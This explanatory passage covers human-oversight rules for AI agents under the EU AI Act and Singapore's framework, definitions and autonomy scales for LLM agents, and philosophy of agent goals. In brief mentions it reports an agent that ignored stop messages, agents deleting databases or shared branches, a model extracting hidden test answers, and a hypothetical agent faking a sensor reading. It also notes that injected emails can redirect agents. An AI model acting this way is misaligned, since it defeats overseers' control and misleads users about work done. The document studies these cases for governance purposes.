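A general-purpose agent complicates this division, because the same program can sort email or CVs. A company that turns such an agent into a high-risk system can become its provider under the Act. The original supplier must then give the company documentation, technical access and information about known failures, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be made high-risk.

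### What Article 14 requires

The main oversight rules are in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
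- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The provider must make these things possible "as appropriate and proportionate", either by building measures into the system or by specifying measures for the deployer to take. The measures must match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. An agent that acts without approval should therefore need stronger safeguards than a program that only makes recommendations.

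The list requires that a person can step in, but not that a person approves the system's actions beforehand. Some existing agents would still have trouble meeting it. A hiring agent that carried on after messages telling it to stop, as Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent did, would hardly satisfy the last requirement. A safe state also means more than switching the program off. If an agent stops halfway through a batch of emails, the overseer needs to know who has already received one.

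Article 14 requires a person's agreement before action in only one case, the remote identification of people from their biometric data, for example by comparing a face in camera footage with a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate. This is a large exception, since police and border authorities are among the most likely users.

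These duties do not apply yet. The July amendments moved their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I. The EU says it delayed them mainly because the technical standards that would help companies comply and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready on time.

Systems already on the market by then are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. For an agent, the exemption may depend on whether replacing its language model counts as a significant change. The amendments do not settle this, and suppliers often replace their models.

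### Singapore's framework

Singapore's digital development minister announced the country's framework for AI agents on January 22, 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first of its kind. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

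The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It describes agents as usually having some independence in planning, deciding and acting "over multiple steps to achieve a user-defined goal", and concentrates on those built on generative models. The phrase "over multiple steps" excludes a simple router like MRKL's, which the EU's definition would probably include.

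IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide for itself what to do. An agent that can read any file but change none may have a lot of autonomy and still do little damage.

The framework recommends requiring a person's approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
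- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making a payment or sending a message;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the task;
- limits set by the user, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

In one of the framework's case studies, the software company Dayos scored every type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, directly with the employee who asked, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

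IMDA prefers limits built into software to instructions in a prompt. For OpenClaw, it advises enforcing approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction. It also advises blocking an action by default when the person who should approve it can't be reached.

Responsibility starts with the organisation that deploys the agent. Model developers, tool suppliers and agent builders also affect the result, so IMDA advises the deployer to specify in its contracts who handles matters such as security and data protection. Inside the deploying organisation, leaders decide what the agent may be used for, while product teams test and monitor it and teach people to use it. Employees who use it are responsible for completing their training, following the rules and reporting faults.

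The EU places the design duty on the provider instead. Once the rules apply, a small employer that buys a hiring agent in the EU can expect the provider to have built in a way to stop it. Singapore's framework advises the employer to check for such controls itself, and to limit what it uses the agent for if they are missing.

### An agent that rejects job applicants

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job. An agent reads them, scores them against the job description, selects 20 people for interview and emails rejections to the other 380 that night.

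In the EU this is a high-risk use. The Act exempts systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk of harm, which might cover an agent that only schedules interviews but could hardly cover one that decides who gets them.

| Step | EU AI Act: a person must be able to | Singapore: the employer should |
|---|---|---|
| The agent scores the applications | Interpret the scores and disregard them | Give the recruiter a short explanation, including the risk or a confidence score |
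| The agent selects 20 people | Override the selection | Have a person approve it as a high-stakes decision |
| The agent sends 380 rejections | Stop the agent safely and reverse a rejection | Have a person approve them before they go out, because nobody can unsend an email |
| Applicants receive the result | (Article 14 gives applicants no role) | Name a person whom applicants can contact if they are dissatisfied |

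There is a good argument that Article 14 requires the provider to build in a pause before the agent sends emails, since the oversight measures must match the agent's autonomy and risks. On a literal reading, it might be enough that a recruiter could see the scores, reverse a rejection and halt the agent, even if they didn't monitor the run. But if all the emails go out within a minute, the recruiter couldn't stop them in time and could reverse a rejection only after the applicant had been told.

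The AI Act leaves EU data-protection law in place, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are made solely by automated means. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. There are exceptions, but an employer that lets an agent reject applicants without human involvement cannot assume it has until December 2027 to change this.

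Singapore's framework includes hiring examples from two companies. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps a person involved in the shortlist and the final selection. It trains recruiters to expect certain mistakes, such as an agent misreading an unusual career. The software company Workday tells users that its recruiting agent can assess candidates but cannot make hiring decisions.

With a checkpoint at the shortlist, a recruiter can still miss applicants the agent wrongly rejected. The recruiter may approve 20 good candidates and never look at the other 380, and an applicant with an unusual career is more likely to be among those 380. To protect wrongly rejected applicants, the recruiter would have to review at least some of the rejections, ideally those where the agent was least certain.

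### Whether the overseer oversees anything

Critics of such rules object that a law can require an overseer without making the oversight effective. Spending even ten seconds on each of the 380 rejections would take the recruiter over an hour, so the recruiter might approve them all with one click, much as Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports a similar concern among practitioners. They said that oversight does not solve every problem and depends on whether the person has enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to notice when something is wrong.

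Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", so a provider whose screen showed only a name and an "approve" button would probably fail. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and people can know about a bias and still have it. The July amendments also softened a separate duty on staff knowledge, so employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee a particular level.

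IMDA addresses the objection more directly, accepting that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale. It recommends saving their attention for the checkpoints and leaving the rest to automated monitoring. It also advises employers to require a written reason for approving or rejecting high-risk actions, and to make sure staff keep the skills to do the work themselves. The May revision added two ways to audit reviewers, by measuring how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A low override rate or very fast responses may mean they are approving actions without reading them.

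The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If the agent wrongly rejected 2% of the 380 applicants, a recruiter who caught every mistake would overrule it about eight times, and one who read nothing would never overrule it. Both rates look low, so an employer that does not know the agent's error rate cannot tell whether the recruiter is checking its decisions.

Planting errors would give the employer a clearer answer. It could add 20 invented applicants who clearly meet the requirements, mark them for rejection and count how many of those rejections the recruiter overturns. A recruiter who overturned five would be catching a quarter of such mistakes, and at that rate about six of the eight real applicants would still be rejected. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests for Article 14, from checklists to empirical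 studies of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the recruiter has a stop button and has completed a course, but finding out whether they notice a bad rejection requires an empirical test, which takes far more time and money.

Neither text requires such a test. The EU can fine companies for breaking its rules, but it has not finished the standards that would help companies show that their oversight works. Singapore's framework gives more practical advice but sets no penalty for ignoring it. Its case studies of X0PA and Workday include no figures on how often recruiters overrule the agents, or how often they are right to do so.

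## Definitions of an LLM agent proposed since 2024

Singapore's framework acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent, but not for lack of proposals. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls collecting 211 definitions from Twitter users and having Google's Gemini sort them into 13 groups. The proposals agree about most clear cases and disagree about systems near the boundary, so four such systems make a useful test:

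- a chatbot with one tool, a web search, whose model decides whether to search and whether to search again;
- a document pipeline, in which one model call extracts the figures from each incoming invoice, a second writes a summary, and ordinary code saves both;
- a coding agent, Claude Code;
- a thermostat.

### Who controls the steps

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, uses "agentic systems" as a general term for workflows, in which code written in advance determines how models and tools run, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use. LangChain's control-flow definition from the same year is similar, but it also includes a router that picks between two paths, which Anthropic counts as a workflow.

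By this test the document pipeline is a workflow and Claude Code is an agent. The thermostat is neither, because it has no language model. The chatbot's classification depends on how it searches. If the model runs one search and answers, it is what Anthropic calls an "augmented LLM", a building block for both workflows and agents. If it reads the results and keeps searching until it has enough information, it directs its own process and counts as an agent.

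Two of Anthropic's five workflow patterns resemble agents because a model determines how much work gets done. In one, a central model splits a task into subtasks that were not defined beforehand and hands them to other models. Anthropic suggests it for coding products that change many files at once. In the other, one model criticises another's output in a loop, and for a search task it also decides whether to search further. The programmer fixes only the general arrangement, such as splitting the task, delegating the parts and combining the results.

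The unclear line between workflows and agents matters little for Anthropic's article, which is meant to advise developers. Anthropic recommends a workflow when a task is predictable, and an agent when nobody can foresee the number of steps. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound. A developer can usually tell whether the steps can be written down, even without knowing what to call the result. In a post with the same title as Anthropic's article, *Building effective agents*, Willison (2024) praised Schluntz and Zhang for giving a clear definition and using it throughout.

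Willison settled on his own version in September 2025: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The phrase "to achieve a goal" means the loop has a stopping condition. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal, but decided against it because in products such as Claude Code one model can set a goal for another. He also left out long-term memory. The loop already keeps earlier tool calls and results in the conversation, and developers can give the agent extra tools to remember more.

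The search chatbot passes Willison's test, and the pipeline fails because its models have no tools and no loop. The thermostat would fail even if the test did not require a language model, because it has a target but never finishes.

Willison's definition puts the search chatbot in the same class as Claude Code, although the chatbot can only read web pages and Claude Code can delete a database. This is reasonable for programmers, who build both in much the same way. Willison expects non-programmers to mean something else by "agent". He most dislikes using the word for software that replaces employees, because a program cannot take responsibility for what it does.

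### Independence and "agentwashing"

According to Willison, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, often describes agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently". This definition covers what the customer gets but not how the system works. The document pipeline fits it fairly well because it can process invoices overnight without supervision. Claude Code fits it less well in Manual mode, where the user approves most edits. Only the word "AI" excludes a thermostat, which also works independently.

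OpenAI has not used the word "agent" consistently. An agent in its Agents SDK, a software library released in March 2025, is close to Willison's definition of tools in a loop, while the "ChatGPT agent" it launched in July operates a web browser. Lazzaro (2025) reported in Fortune in March that OpenAI seemed to change and contradict its own definitions frequently. She added that the confusion made it impossible for companies choosing software to compare products' performance figures.

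A few days after the launch of ChatGPT agent, Yoav Shoham complained in *OpenAI lit the spark, but real agents require more than hype* that companies apply the word "agent" to almost any tool that uses AI or strings commands together, which makes limited products look revolutionary. He called this "agentwashing" and warned that the word may lose its meaning before the technology matures. Wooldridge and Jennings had a similar fear in 1995. In the 1990s, Shoham developed agent-oriented programming, in which a programmer specifies an agent's beliefs and commitments, and he later co-wrote the MRKL paper.

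Shoham advises readers to look at how independent a product really is, what its limits are and who oversees it. He doesn't say how much independence is enough, so his essay can't settle borderline cases. In his main example, automated support for Cursor, an AI programming assistant, told customers they could use the software on only one device, though no such rule existed. That is a serious fault, but being unreliable doesn't stop a system from being an agent.

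Shoham also has a commercial interest, because he is co-chief executive of AI21 and the same essay recommends the company's "enterprise agent system", Maestro. He describes it as a combination of language models, data and task-specific tools, a description that also fits MRKL. He does not say whether Maestro's model chooses the next step, which a buyer would need to know to tell whether it is an agent or a workflow.

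Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, examined 22 systems from research papers and vendors' documentation and found some consistency in product labels. "Copilot" typically meant a router that passes requests to specialised components inside another program, such as a spreadsheet, while the user confirms each step. Vendors used "agent" for products that plan and carry out several steps and show the user only the outcome.

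The evidence on copilots is limited. Weber compared nine copilots, and sources confirmed the router design for four and contradicted it for one. She inferred or observed the design in two others and could not establish it for the remaining two. Still, a customer who sees the label change from "copilot" to "agent" has some reason to expect fewer chances to intervene.

### From any model call to a strict minimum

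Weber's own definition is much broader than the usage she found. She counts any "prompt-and-response system component" as an agent, with or without tools. The document pipeline therefore contains two agents, one for each model call, and a chatbot is an agent even without its search tool. This lets her compare very different products by how many agent calls each makes per task and whether code or a model determines that number. The drawback is that an agent need not act, and Weber herself writes that a language model "cannot act; it can only produce text".

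Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues for the opposite approach. Bent compares two papers from one AI conference, both about "agents". In one, several language models work together on medical decisions. In the other, programs learn games such as hide-and-seek by reinforcement learning. Researchers then build competing benchmarks on different assumptions about what an agent is, and the confusion can spread to policy. Bent proposes three minimum requirements:

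1. *Environmental impact.* The system takes actions that change its surroundings in a lasting and measurable way.
2. *Goal-directed behaviour.* It pursues its goals through several planned steps and adapts them to circumstances, and does more than optimise a fixed target.
3. *State awareness.* It keeps a record of the state of its environment, and that record persists between interactions.

The search chatbot fails the first requirement because searching changes nothing. Neither the pipeline nor the thermostat plans, although the thermostat does change the room's temperature. Claude Code passes if its files and saved transcripts count as the record. Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case whose status depends on how the developer built the system.

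Bent grades systems that pass as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and autonomy. But Bent does not apply the three minimum requirements consistently. Expert systems with fixed rules fail partly because they cannot learn, though learning is not one of them. A standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, although Bent notes that it can't improve with experience. Bent's example of threshold-level temporal coherence is a smart-home system that holds a temperature and remembers recent preferences, which is very similar to the excluded thermostat.

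Two more definitions fall between Weber's and Bent's. In their 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues require an agent to act, observe the effect and adapt how it acts in response. The thermostat does not qualify because it observes the effect of its actions but always follows the same rule. A chatbot that rewords a failed search qualifies if adapting within one conversation is enough. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents in practice used a looser definition, which covers any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Anthropic chose it because it could see its customers' individual tool calls but could not reliably group them into sessions, and so could not tell whether a loop was running.

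| Definition | Search chatbot | Document pipeline | Claude Code | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024: the model directs the process | Yes, if it can keep searching | No | Yes | No |
| Willison: tools in a loop to achieve a goal | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Altman: does work for you independently | Unclear | Yes, if it runs unattended | Depends on the approval setting | Only if it counts as AI |
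| Weber: any prompt-and-response component | Yes | Contains two agents | Yes | No |
| Bent: impact, goals and state | No | No | Yes | No |
| van Duijn and colleagues: acts, observes, adapts | Yes, if it rewords failed searches | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, 2026: has tools for taking actions | Yes | Only if a model has a tool | Yes | No |

### Five levels based on the user's role

Other researchers sort agents into levels instead of setting a single threshold. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They illustrate five levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, its tools and the computer are the same at every level.

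1. *Operator (L1).* The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked.
2. *Collaborator (L2).* The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. *Consultant (L3).* The agent leads and consults the user about preferences and direction. The user can comment and request changes but not directly edit the work.
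4. *Approver (L4).* The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
5. *Observer (L5).* The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its activity log and has an emergency off-switch, but no other control.

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent can be at L1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention (in a loose sense) and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

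They suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. To test the level, evaluators would first run the agent without help, then increase user involvement until it completed enough of its tasks.

This test does not fully match the definition because its result depends on both an agent's design and its ability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate. A weak agent designed never to consult anyone would fail the first round and receive a lower level because it needed help to succeed, even though its design gives the user no larger role.

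### Four dimensions

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe AI agents using four scales, each from 0 to 5. They derived the scales partly from seven earlier definitions, including Franklin and Graesser's.

- *Autonomy (A)* is the capacity to act without outside direction. Its levels adapt those for self-driving cars.
- *Efficacy (E)* is the power to affect the environment.
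- *Goal complexity (GC)* runs from one simple goal, through goals that the agent must split into many competing subgoals, to agents that generate goals of their own.
- *Generality (G)* runs from a single task to every kind of cognitive task that people do.

Efficacy combines how much the agent can change with where it acts. Its impact may be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. Its environment may be simulated, mediated (so that it affects the world only through people) or physical. If each is numbered from 1 to 3 in that order, the scores in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix follow a simple rule:

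E = impact + environment − 1

An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. A constrained agent in the physical world scores 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, the same as an agent with intermediate impact that works through people.

Together the four scores make an "agentic profile", and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give four examples:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
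| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend the profiles to help regulators match safeguards to each agent. They suggest periodic review may be enough for an agent at A.1, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. High efficacy calls for stronger safety measures, and complex goals make it harder to verify that an agent is doing what people want. A profile can change when a developer adds a tool or memory, even if the model stays the same.

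### Claude Code on both scales

The *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public database, rates the program from L1 to L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, depending on its mode. The entry describes the product as it was at the end of 2025 and treats plan mode as most like a simple chatbot. L2 seems a better fit for plan mode, since the user can rewrite Claude's plan directly.

Manual mode also fits L2 best, because the user approves most edits and commands and can take over at any time. The L4 name "approver" is a little misleading, since a user at that level approves only a few important actions. Auto mode is close to L4, because the harness brings in the user mainly after repeated blocks. When Anthropic changed the default in August 2026, many new sessions therefore started about two levels higher with the same model. This supports Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is a design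 decision.

The profile of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is the best guide to placing Claude Code on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales. Claude Code in Manual mode fits autonomy level A.3, where a system does most tasks itself but relies on a person for critical decisions. Auto mode is closer to A.4, where the system works alone under normal conditions and a person steps in when those conditions fail. Claude Code's goal complexity is about GC.4 and its generality is at least G.3, regardless of mode.

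Efficacy is the difficult dimension to rate, because most LLM agents work in environments that fall between its categories. When Claude Code deletes a company's live database, for example, the environment is not simulated, no person acts as an intermediary, and the agent has not touched a physical object. An intermediate impact would be rated E.3 if the database counts as a mediated environment and E.4 if it counts as a physical one.

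The two autonomy scales also number their levels differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats A.3 as equivalent to L2. This equivalence holds for Claude Code in Manual mode but not for AlphaGo. AlphaGo is also at A.3, because people start its games and handle technical problems, but during a game it makes every move itself while its user only watches, which is closer to L5.

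### Whether a scale settles the dispute

Grading removes the need to decide whether a borderline system is an agent, but people then have to agree on what to grade. If only the user's role matters, an unattended invoice pipeline is at L5 and outranks Claude Code, though it would rank far below Claude Code on goal complexity. Staufer and colleagues rate HubSpot's Breeze, a business product of this kind, at L5 when changes in a database trigger it automatically. A thermostat has constrained impact on the physical world and so scores E.3 for efficacy, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. This match is a reason to treat the efficacy scores as only initial guidance, which is how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe them.

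The word "autonomy" can refer to several different measurements. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 by how independently the agent seemed to be operating. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working averaged 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A regulator worried about harm would therefore learn little from the autonomy score alone. Autonomy could also be measured by how long an agent works. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, yet a short turn and a long one could be at the same level on Feng and colleagues' scale.

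To choose products for their index, Staufer and colleagues turned both graded schemes into a yes-or-no test. A system had to reach L2, make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools, have write access to a computer and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be publicly available and to have a large audience or an important developer. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30.

A chatbot that can only search the web passes Willison's test but would fail Staufer and colleagues' criteria because it lacks write access. Thirteen of the 30 products they included were business platforms that typically embed model-driven actions in a workflow builder, and Anthropic's 2024 definition would often class these as workflows rather than agents. Staufer and colleagues' cut-offs make sense because they wanted to document products that can affect the world. Someone estimating the cost of running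 such products would care more about whether the model determines the number of steps.

The graded accounts are still an improvement, because they replace an argument about a word with questions that people can investigate. A buyer can find out, for example, whether a product can delete files without approval, and one who knows this is less exposed to agentwashing. But the choice of axis can matter. If a law imposed extra duties from L4 upwards, Claude Code would be covered in auto mode and exempt in Manual mode, yet in Anthropic's experiment the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. Feng and colleagues' scale measures how much the user is involved, and a regulator would have to measure separately how likely a person or an automated check was to stop a harmful action.

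## Do LLM agents have goals of their own?

The top level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal-complexity scale is for agents that generate their own goals. Today's LLM agents normally get their goals from a user, which is the strongest reason to say they fall short of the classical idea of an agent. Franklin and Graesser counted goals supplied from outside as a program's own, but many philosophers require more than that. Some doubt that an LLM agent pursues any goal at all, whoever supplied it.

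Shea's *Representation and Agency* distinguishes instrumentalist accounts of goals, which require only that a system's behaviour show the right pattern, from realist accounts, which also require real internal representations of certain kinds. LLM agents satisfy instrumentalist accounts more easily than realist ones.

### Goals that predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the best-known instrumentalist account. Taking this stance towards a system means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting its behaviour from them. Dennett holds that if the predictions are good, the system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025, *AI Wellbeing*).

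A person watching a chess program can predict some of its moves by assuming that it wants to capture the queen. Similarly, if a user has asked Claude Code to repair a failing test, a person can assume that it wants the test to pass and predict that it will probably open the test, edit the code and run the test again, which nobody could work out from the network's parameters.

According to Dennett, a thermometer does not want to show the right temperature, because its mechanism explains its behaviour well enough, as with Shoham's light switch. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* also excludes the pocket calculator, because it has no state that it continually seeks or maintains.

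*Measuring Goal-Directedness (2024)* treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, scoring a system by how accurately an assumed goal predicts its behavior. But according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents (2026)*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such measures work poorly when a goal is vague, when the agent is uncertain or when several agents interact. Vague goals are common in practice. When Claude tried to delete branches from a shared server, the user had asked it only to "clean up old branches", and several different goals would have predicted the same command.

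Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that people wrongly assume language model agents can sustain coherent goals. Among the problems they list are hallucination and jailbreaking, in which someone words a prompt to make a model ignore its limits. For Dennett, such failures would be a reason to rely on an attributed goal less, or for a shorter time. If an attacker's email can redirect an agent, we can use the user's goal to predict what the agent does only until it reads the email.

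### A causal test

A system can behave, by accident, as if it had a goal. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size. They therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions affected the world differently.

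Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

- going right: *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70
- going left: *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

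The mouse should go right. If an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, the two results swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn this will go left. It will also switch direction if the ice changes in a way that makes the mouse usually slip the wrong way, so the mouse counts as an agent by this test.

A further step separates ends from means. If the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it stands, it has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice. Its position therefore mattered only as a means to the cheese.

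A thermostat switches on a heater whenever the room is cold. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy generally is not one, because it no longer changes.

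An LLM agent also runs on fixed weights (the network's parameters), so it might seem to fail for the same reason. Kenton and colleagues give no example with a language model, but the altered heater can be adapted into one. Suppose a user asks an LLM agent to keep a room at 20 degrees, using one tool to read the thermometer and another to switch the heater on or off.

1. The thermometer reads 17 degrees, and the model switches the heater on.
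2. The next reading is 16. The harness adds it to the prompt.
3. The model may wait, or try the switch again, and the temperature keeps falling.
4. If the model concludes that the heater now cools, it switches it off. From then on it uses the heater only when the room is too warm.

An engineer could also add a sentence to the tool's description saying that the unit now cools, and a capable model would then avoid the mistake from the start. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people adapt when they learn that their actions have new consequences. An engineer can explain such a change to an LLM agent in words, as Kenton and colleagues note one can easily do with a person.

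Whether the agent has changed its *policy* depends on what counts as part of the agent. The weights fix how the model responds to every possible prompt, and they are the same at step 4 as at step 1. But the agent as a whole includes the harness and the growing prompt, and this larger system now responds differently to a cold room. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables a researcher includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* criticises the method for this, because two models of essentially the same situation can give opposite answers.

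The larger system seems the better choice here, since the user relies on it to heat the room. An LLM agent then passes the test during a single run if it does adapt. How reliably it adapts varies with the model and the task.

Training passes the test separately from any single run. A model trained in thousands of simulated rooms where heaters cool the air would learn to leave them off in the cold. But training and a single run can have different goals, since training reinforces whatever earns reward, while the user wants a warm room.

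Separating ends from means could show which goal an agent pursues in a given run. Suppose an agent assigned to heat a room to 20 degrees can edit the file that stores the temperature readings. If it writes "20" into the file and leaves the room cold, it was pursuing the reading rather than a warm room. GPT-5.6 Sol did much the same in METR's tests when it extracted an expected answer from hidden source code. An agent therefore does not always pursue the user's goal, even when it has no other assignment.

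### Learning what an action leads to

The philosopher Patrick Butlin gives training a larger role. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, he argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. In supervised learning, a system learns to match given answers, such as the right label for each photograph, and its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which one comes next. A reinforcement learner's actions affect the situations it faces next, so it can learn that an action is worth taking for what it leads to later. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value.

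*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems may act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to predict the results of different actions.

Language models go through both kinds of training, first learning to predict text and then learning from reward. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, summarises how Butlin applied his criterion to them in 2024. A chatbot without the second stage is a borderline case. ChatGPT qualifies, though with the reservation that its training rewarded single replies, not whole conversations. Reflexion, which evaluates its own attempts and uses the evaluations in later ones, clearly qualifies.

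The reservation about single replies applies less to current coding agents, because developers now also train models on tasks that take many tool calls. This training can reinforce a habit such as running the tests early if it tends to lead to a working program an hour later.

Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about whether a trained system that no longer learns has goals of its own. Butlin thinks it may be enough that past learning can explain why the system acts as it does now. For Kenton and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the system would still adapt. An LLM agent that adapts within a run meets both criteria, but one that has only learned good habits meets only Butlin's.

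Dung combines several of these ideas in five graded dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). Agency is separate from consciousness, since a system might pursue goals without experiencing anything. Dung defines all five dimensions without reference to experience.

Dung uses Dennett's standard for the lowest level of goal-directedness. A higher level requires a system to represent how valuable an outcome is and which actions lead to it, and to choose on that basis instead of from habit. Psychologists test animals for this by making a reward less attractive. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and stops pressing as soon as it no longer wants the food, it was acting to get the food and not from habit.

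One could test an LLM agent in a similar way, by telling it halfway through a job that nobody needs the result any more. The incident with Summer Yue's runaway OpenClaw agent is not a clean test, because the model may not have received her messages in time.

In *Agency as a functional kind (2026)*, the essence of agency is a related ability to model what would happen if the system acted differently. This requirement is stricter than Kenton and colleagues' test, which a system could pass by trial and error.

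Dung rates ChatGPT low on autonomy because it does nothing until someone sends a prompt. OpenClaw would rate higher because its daemon runs the model on a schedule. But Dung's higher level also requires a system to learn from its surroundings and develop new goals that its designer did not intentionally give it, as cats and other mammals do. A timer that starts the same email check every morning does not meet that requirement.

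### Desires stored in a file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that some LLM agents have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. A language model ran each resident, who had a written life story, a set of goals and a growing file of memories.

One resident's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The harness put this goal into the prompt along with a summary of important memories, and the model wrote a plan for the day. The resident went around town inviting the others, asked what they would like to do and added their suggestions to the plan.

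Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this with the main theories of what a desire is:

- Under dispositionalism, to desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The resident tended to do what would make the party happen.
- Under interpretationism, which includes Dennett's view, a system has a desire if that desire makes sense of its behaviour. Without the party, the resident's conversations have little in common.
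- Under representationalism, a desire is an internal representation with the right content and the right effects. The resident's file contains a sentence about the party, and that sentence helps to cause what the resident does.

The third point is the most striking because many philosophers have wondered what form such representations take in the brain. In an LLM agent, they are English sentences that people can read, although the model that interprets them is still hard to inspect.

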